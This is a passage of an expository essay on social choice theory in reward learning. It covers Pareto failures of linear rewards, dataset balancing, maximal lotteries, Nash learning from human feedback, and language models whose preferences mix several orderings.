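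The negative of that sum, used as a reward, then fits the data about as well as unrestricted rewards could, but it ranks c₀ below c₁ even though every annotator prefers c₀. Hollender and Kraiczy rule out alternatives by placing k + 1 responses on each of k lines. If c₀ and c₁ coincided, no other polynomial of degree k or less would fit equally well, and moving c₀ slightly away from c₁ barely changes the best polynomial. The construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

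The Pareto condition can fail in the same way for small neural networks. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if the parameters are kept within a suitable finite bound. The units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a limited number of regions, so with enough responses, some region must contain three that don't lie on a line. These three determine the network's slope in that region. The proof uses 27 responses for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10.

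Every fixed network size has a bad dataset, but for any given set of responses, a large enough network can fit a separate reward to each one. If the annotators compared every pair, training such a network to the optimum would satisfy the Pareto condition on those responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as long as the architecture stays fixed.

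### Balancing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy get a positive result by restricting the data instead of changing the reward function. Each comparison has a difference vector, the features of one response minus those of the other. They assume that these vectors have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Training a linear reward function then satisfies the Pareto condition, as long as at least two annotators' reward vectors point in different directions. The result holds for any convex, differentiable loss function that never decreases, is bounded below and is increasing at zero. It also covers comparisons that aren't in the data, so if every annotator prefers one response to another, the learned reward function ranks that response higher too.

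For the Bradley-Terry loss, there is a short way to see why. The loss for a pair whose winner leads by a reward gap t can be written as

log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) = log(e^(t/2) + e^(−t/2)) − t/2.

The first term stays the same if the other response wins. Its sum over evenly spread comparisons depends only on the length of θ, not its direction. The second term sums to a multiple of the dot product between θ and the sum of the annotators' directions, each scaled to length 1. The best θ therefore points along that sum. If every annotator favours some change in the features, that change also has a positive dot product with the sum.

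With balanced data, the annotators in the length-and-accuracy example would produce weights proportional to −0.17 for length and 0.65 for accuracy. The reward now ranks c′ above c. Because a and b differ only in length, it also ranks b above a, even though two thirds of the annotators prefer a. Pairwise majority consistency therefore fails even with balanced data, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for a general class of losses.

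They doubt that this is a defect. If each annotator has one of two directions, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to switch completely from one direction to the other when the first direction's share of annotators falls from just above half to just below. An average of the two is often more sensible. That seems right when the two groups are similar in size, and it weakens one of the two complaints against loss-based training.

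To apply the result, Hollender and Kraiczy propose what they call dataset design. Before calculating the loss, a developer would divide each difference vector by its length. This is necessary because the Pareto condition can fail even with evenly spread directions if the lengths depend on the direction. The developer would then look for directions that the comparisons rarely cover, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Finally, the developer would give more weight to comparisons in the neglected directions, or collect new ones. How many comparisons a developer would need is still an open problem.

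A harder problem is that "evenly spread" depends on the units of the features. Comparisons that cover all directions equally when length is measured in hundreds of words will bunch together when length is measured in words. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether the feature space has any natural standard of balance, which is close to Tarsney's question about the measure in the Borda rule. A feature space with hundreds of dimensions may also contain directions that don't correspond to any difference between real texts, and collecting more data could not cover those directions.

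### When no linear reward can comply

So far we have assumed that each annotator's ranking comes from a direction, which guarantees that some linear reward respects all the unanimous pairs. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* and ask when a linear reward can satisfy the conditions at all.

The method starts with a list of every pair (a, b) in which a majority prefers a to b, and requires a to get a higher reward than b. If the majorities form cycles, it ranks the responses by how many majority contests each one loses, fewest first, and drops any pair that contradicts this ranking. A unanimous pair always survives, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has fewer losses.

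A linear reward can satisfy all the required pairs unless there are weights μ, none of them negative and not all zero, for which

Σ μ_ab (x(a) − x(b)) = 0,

where the sum runs over the required pairs. If such weights exist, a reward that was positive on every difference would also be positive on their weighted sum, which is impossible because the sum is zero. For example, suppose three responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and b must beat both of the others. The differences are 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so no linear reward will do.

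The test can fail only when there are many responses relative to the number of features. A linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses in general position (so that, for instance, no three lie on a line). With 768 features, it can therefore rank any 769 such responses in any order, but datasets of human comparisons usually contain far more responses.

When no linear reward complies, Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far short the best one falls. They give each response's reward its own adjustment, called slack, and use a linear program to find the smallest total slack that satisfies every required pair by a small margin. A total of zero proves that a linear reward can comply, but a positive total may only mean that the margin was too large for the permitted weights.

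A new response has no slack adjustment, so the developer can score it using only the linear part. Minimising total slack may also produce a poor linear part. In one example, four responses have feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only annotator prefers the third response, followed by the second, the fourth and the first. Minimising slack gives a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would reverse only two. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for every pair on which it falls short of the margin.

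They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions and used either all 768 features from a standard text encoder or a smaller number derived from them. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each linear reward reversed.

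| Features | Unanimous pairs: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs: penalised program | All required pairs: Bradley-Terry | All required pairs: penalised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 23.9 | 20.6 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 13.3 |
| 768 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 1.4 |

The program always reversed fewer pairs overall, but Bradley-Terry did better on unanimous pairs in five of the eight tests with reduced features, which included some with 100 questions. This is probably because the program gives a three-to-two majority the same weight as a unanimous vote, while the Bradley-Terry loss gives more weight to the unanimous vote. Someone who cares mainly about the Pareto condition could increase the penalty for reversing unanimous pairs.

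The result in the last row is weak evidence for the method, because Nasipuri and colleagues report no test on questions outside the training data. Ranking four statements on each of 500 questions means getting 1,500 neighbouring pairs right, and a linear function can usually fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels on up to about twice as many points as it has features. With 768 features, the program might have come close to satisfying even random rankings. A limit on the size of each weight and a maximum of 100 steps may also have held back the Bradley-Terry model.

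### Detecting the failure in a large reward model

The theorems establish that a dataset exists on which the best reward of a given kind reverses unanimous preferences, but not that large reward models do this often. A large model has billions of adjustable parameters, including those that produce the features, so it may come close to an unrestricted reward on its training data. The theorems also describe only optimal rewards, and developers rarely train a large model all the way to the optimum.

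But this failure can arise in ordinary conditions. It needs only two similar responses, one of them slightly better in everyone's view, and a disputed feature that favours the other. For example, two long answers might be identical except that one is a sentence shorter and gives the correct dose of a drug. If most annotators like long answers, a reward model could learn to score the longer, incorrect one higher. Later training would then magnify the error. Under the formula that Halpern and colleagues give, the reward gap of 0.04 in the length-and-accuracy example would multiply the odds of c over c′ by about 1.5 at an optimisation strength β of 10, although everyone would want those odds to fall.

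A direct test is to collect pairs on which annotators agree, keep them out of training, and count how often the reward model scores the rejected response higher. Five annotators per pair are too few. If 20% of the population prefers the other response, five random annotators will still all choose the majority's response about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some apparent violations would only reflect real disagreement. The count should also separate pairs of near-identical responses from pairs of very different ones, since the theory predicts failures mainly when the responses are nearly identical.

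A high rate could have several causes, which need different remedies. A developer can tell them apart by applying Nasipuri and colleagues' test to the features that enter the model's last layer, using only the unanimous pairs:

| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No weights on these features respect all the unanimous training pairs | The features miss something that annotators care about | A larger model, or training more of its layers |
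| Such weights exist, but training chose others | The loss sacrificed small unanimous differences, as in Ge and colleagues' theorem | Enforce the unanimous pairs, or rebalance the comparisons |
| The model ranks the unanimous training pairs correctly but reverses new ones | It generalises poorly | More varied comparisons |

If the inputs are written principles, a developer can also construct the difficult cases. The developer takes an existing response, makes a small edit that improves it under every principle, and changes a disputed feature, such as length, in the direction the reward model penalises. The edited response should still get a higher reward than the original.

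## Giving up a single ranking

Arrow required a rule to return a complete and transitive ranking. Jason doesn't need a ranking to hire someone, and a language model doesn't need one to answer a prompt. Both could instead use a rule that returns a lottery, which gives each option a probability. A language model's policy is such a lottery, because it gives each possible response a probability.

### Drawing a theory at random

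Random dictatorship draws one theory, with probability equal to its credence, and follows that theory's first choice. Jason would hire A with probability 30%, B with 30% and C with 40%. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that no theory is the dictator before the draw, so the rule doesn't violate non-dictatorship. It is also the only lottery rule that meets the conditions Allan Gibbard published in 1977, which are closely related to Arrow's.

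The main fault of random dictatorship is that it can't compromise. Suppose one theory scores three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them at 100, 99 and 0. Random dictatorship never picks the second action, although it almost entirely satisfies both theories. Under this rule, Julia, the judge facing a mob, would have a 35% chance of convicting a man she believes innocent. Ecoffet and Lehman report that relaxing Gibbard's conditions makes it possible to design a lottery rule that avoids this fault and still satisfies Arrow's.

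They also object more broadly to any lottery that weights theories by their credence. Suppose an agent could shut down the internet forever. This would be terrible according to theories with 99.9% of the credence, but good according to a theory with 0.1%, on which all technology is bad. Under random dictatorship, the agent has a 0.1% chance of shutting it down at each decision, and about a 63% chance of having done so after 1,000 decisions. The designer could instead draw once, before deployment, to choose a whole policy rather than a single action. But many teams may deploy agents, each with its own draw, and a designer whose credences change would have to draw again.

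### Lotteries that no option beats

Maximal lotteries use the pairwise margins instead of first places. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered them in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later proposed them independently. Write M(x, y) for the credence that x is better than y minus the credence that y is better than x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every option y,

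Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

In other words, an option drawn from p does at least as well on average as any fixed option it might face. In Jason's case A beats B by 40 points, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 40. The maximal lottery gives A 20%, B 40% and C 40%, and it ties with each applicant:

| Opponent | When the draw is A (20%) | When it is B (40%) | When it is C (40%) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
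| A | 0 | 0.4 × −40 = −16 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0 | 0.4 × −20 = −8 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 × −40 = −8 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0 | 0 |

The random dictatorship lottery fails this test, because C beats it by 6 points on average.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets 40% because C beats A by 40 points, a comparison that doesn't involve B. B comes last under the Borda rule, yet the maximal lottery gives it twice A's probability because B is the only applicant who beats C. A lottery that gave B less probability would lose to C.

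A maximal lottery always exists. M is the payoff table of a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a mixed strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least the game's value, which is zero here because the two players are in the same position. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that linear programming finds a maximal lottery efficiently.

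### What the lottery gains

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, so Julia would call for a retrial. The lottery also combines two properties that the rules in earlier sections can't, handling clones and population consistency. Population consistency, a form of the condition behind Young's argument for the Borda rule, requires that any result two electorates share is also a result for the two combined. The Borda rule satisfies it but is sensitive to clones, whereas Ranked Pairs handles clones but isn't population-consistent. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that no rule that returns a set of tied winners can have both properties. For such rules, population consistency also conflicts with choosing Condorcet winners, even with only three options and electorates of at most nine voters.

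Maximal lotteries have all three properties. They also satisfy composition consistency, which specifies how clones should share their probability. Suppose Jason could offer C the job on either of two start dates, and each theory ranks the two offers next to each other. Together, the two offers should get C's 40%, split in the same proportions the rule would use if they were the only options. Random dictatorship violates this. If half the voters rank three options a, b′, b and the other half rank them b, b′, a, it gives b half the probability and b′ none, even though the voters split evenly between b and b′. This happens because the voters who rank a first have no influence on which version of b wins.

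Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options and four background conditions:

- copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result;
- a single voter choosing between two options doesn't get the worse one for certain;
- a lottery that is the only result however often one copies an electorate, when a fixed group joins it, is also a result for that electorate alone;
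- whenever several lotteries tie, one more voter can break the tie.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy a form of contraction consistency. If an option with zero probability drops out, the lottery still ties with or beats everything that remains, so it is still maximal. If A withdraws from Jason's list, B gets the job for certain, but this doesn't violate the condition because A had a 20% chance.

The protection covers only exact clones. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. For example, if 50.1% of annotators prefer y to z, y gets a probability of 1. If a near-copy of y is added that beats y by 50.1 to 49.9 but loses to z by the same amount, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and z's probability rises from zero to a third.

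### What it costs

Maximal lotteries take little account of how strong a majority is. With two options, the winner gets all the probability whether it wins by 51 to 49 or unanimously. This makes maximal lotteries safer than random dictatorship in the internet example, because an option that loses to every other never gets any probability. But it also means the probabilities can change abruptly. Suppose Jason starts with 40% credence in virtue theory and 30% in each of the other two theories, and then becomes more confident in consequentialism, which ranks the applicants C, A, B. His other credences fall in proportion.

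| Credence in consequentialism | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 44% | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 49% | 2% | 42% | 56% |
| 51% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As consequentialism gains credence, B's probability of being chosen more than doubles, although consequentialism ranks B last, and then falls to zero once consequentialism has a majority of the credence. A is twice as likely as B to be chosen at first but soon only a third as likely, although the only theory that gained credence prefers A to B. If we rank the applicants by their probabilities, this reversal violates Updating Consistency, and MacAskill and colleagues rejected Condorcet methods for violating the same condition.

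Using chance also needs a defence. Tossing a coin can be fair to people with equal claims, but this defence doesn't apply to theories because they can't be treated unfairly. The applicants may deserve an equal chance, but Jason's theories should already include that moral view. A lottery also can't have higher expected choiceworthiness than the best option in it, because its expected score is an average of the options' scores.

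The best argument for a maximal lottery is that no applicant beats it on average, while every applicant loses to some other, but this holds only before the draw. If the draw picks B, Jason is 70% confident that A would be better, and he seems to have as much reason to reconsider as if he had picked B himself. The argument therefore looks weak for a single decision by one person. From the uncovered set, Jason at least learns that his theories don't settle the matter, and he can then look for further reasons.

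When a language model answers the same prompt for a million users, however, the probabilities become the shares of users who receive each answer, and variety may be valuable in itself. The harder question is then which shares to aim for.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. The payoff of one policy against another is the probability that people prefer its response. The method looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

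max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a single prompt with finitely many responses and no other terms in the objective, the solution is exactly a maximal lottery. The probability of winning is (1 + m)/2, where m is the margin as a fraction, so the game on win probabilities has the same solutions as the game on margins.

Nobody can list every possible response and solve a linear program, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, training the model against responses from its own earlier versions. Several more recent methods do this. In the hiring data, always switching to the best reply to the latest version would cycle without settling, because the best reply to C is B, to B is A, and to A is C. In practice, developers also penalise each policy for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The game then has exactly one equilibrium,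 but that equilibrium is no longer exactly a maximal lottery.

Halpern and colleagues also report a welfare guarantee for maximal lotteries. Assume each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each chooses by a Bradley-Terry model with reward gaps multiplied by η. When η is large, annotators nearly always pick the response they like better, so their choices show little about how strongly they prefer it. The distortion of a method is the best possible average reward divided by the average it achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. For large η, pooled Bradley-Terry training without a penalty has a distortion of at least about η, and the known upper limit grows with η². Maximal lotteries have a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee lower distortion. The advantage is modest, since at η = 20 maximal lotteries guarantee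 only about a tenth of the best possible average reward.

The developer also has to choose the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which functions of the pairwise preferences give good results. The choice matters whenever there is a cycle, as the hiring data show:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin | 20% | 40% | 40% |
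| Only who wins | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The cube of the margin | 6% | 47% | 47% |

A Condorcet winner gets probability 1 under all three payoffs because its payoff against every rival is positive. Brandl and Brandt mention that the cubed version keeps composition consistency but loses population consistency.

Shi and colleagues establish necessary and sufficient conditions on the payoff for Condorcet consistency, for mixed policies, and for Smith consistency. Smith consistency requires the policy to use only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it.

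They also prove a negative result about preference matching, which is training a policy to match a target, such as giving each response in proportion to its support. No payoff that is a smooth and learnable function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee that the game has a unique equilibrium equal to the target, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. For example, if the payoff is the margin and 73% of users prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium gives that answer every time. Nash-based training can therefore respect majorities, but it doesn't suit a developer who wants the minority's answer to appear 27% of the time.

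Halpern and colleagues describe another approach that comes closer to that aim. The developer fits a small set of weighted reward models so that their combined choices match the population's pairwise preferences. In the hiring data, three rewards with weights of 30, 30 and 40 reproduce every majority exactly, which no single reward can do. If the developer draws one of them at random for each answer and optimises it fully, the result is random dictatorship, which cannot compromise.

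### What a richer reward model can't fix

A developer who keeps a single reward might hope that a larger model would fit cyclic data better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates two reasons why a reward fits badly. It divides a reward model into an embedding of the response and a final part that turns the embedding into a score, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward.

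For a pair of responses y and y′, let p be the share of choices in favour of y. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from this one. KL(p‖q) measures how badly a prediction of q fits choices made with probability p, and is zero only if the two are equal. The excess loss, meaning the training loss above the lowest that any predictor could reach, is then exactly

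average KL(p‖p̃) + average KL(p̃‖σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

The first term is the embedding loss, caused by treating different responses as the same. The second is the agreement cost, caused by preferences that no single reward can reproduce (or "rationalise").

In the paper's example, three responses have the yes-or-no features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of choices favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. An embedding with only the first feature merges the first and third responses. An embedding with both features separates all three, but a perfect fit would need a reward gap of log 2 at each step around the cycle. Those gaps would add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, but reward gaps around a cycle always add up to zero.

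If the developer draws the responses equally often and finds the best reward for each embedding, the losses are:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| First feature | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss:

2e + ½ℓ²C, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

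Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. C is the probability that, as seen through the embedding, three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least δ above one half, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided majority. The theorem also assumes that the reward never predicts a more lopsided split for a pair than p̃ does. With both features and δ = 1/6, the bound is about 0.012, roughly a third of the true loss.

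Dong and colleagues show that as an embedding gains detail, e can't rise and a lower bound on C can't fall. They conclude that the largest embedding can be worse than a medium-sized one. That doesn't follow if the final part of the model can be any function of the embedding, because it can then give the same rewards as it did before the detail was added. The lowest achievable loss on the full population therefore can't rise, and in the example it stays at 0.038. The decomposition does show that more detail may stop helping beyond some point, because the remaining loss comes from cycles.

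Their experiments used synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, as predicted. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The best achievable total can't rise as the embedding grows, so the increase at larger sizes must come from how they fitted the rewards. They also tested direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In those tests they kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of merged responses, so the results don't show what retraining at each size would achieve.

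They also study repeated rounds in which the embedding and reward adapt to the data, and the language model then shifts towards high-reward responses. Neither source of loss has to shrink over these rounds, and the total loss grew in a ten-round synthetic test. The process can settle only when every response still in use has the same reward. This need not be alarming, since a model that keeps moving towards higher rewards stops only when there are none left to gain.

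If the preference data is cyclic, a bigger reward model won't remove the cycle. A preference model that takes both responses as input together can represent it, and so can a weighted set of rewards.

### When one annotator has several orderings

So far each input has had one ranking, and cycles have come from combining those rankings. Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and a single model can produce cycles by itself. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit. They repeated every comparison with four wordings and with the items in both orders.

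The researchers first tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If it could, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this pattern by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. Picking A over C only 60% of the time would break the pattern without forming a cycle, but some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

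Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each answer, the mixture draws one ordering according to fixed weights. It then picks an option using that ordering's scores or, with some probability, at random. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
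|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The asterisks mark fits that didn't converge well. Values near 5 are also doubtful, because 5 was the maximum and the method recovered five orderings less reliably in tests on artificial data. In nine of the 28 cases, one ordering was essentially enough.

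The researchers tested whether the extra orderings were just fitting noise by hiding a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicting the answers. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence against a single ordering but weaker evidence that the orderings found are real, because the researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar data and that they have no independent check on the components.

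Some of the orderings look like moral outlooks. In human answers to the car dilemmas, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first. Other orderings are plainly mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two components that together have 41% of the weight, and 41st in its largest component.

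A developer who uses such a model as an annotator should therefore find out what its orderings differ on before choosing a rule. If they differ on the size of Denver, the developer can look up the answer. If they differ on whom to protect, the developer could treat each ordering as a separate input, but would still need to decide how much influence to give it, because the fitted weight only measures how often the model answers according to that ordering.
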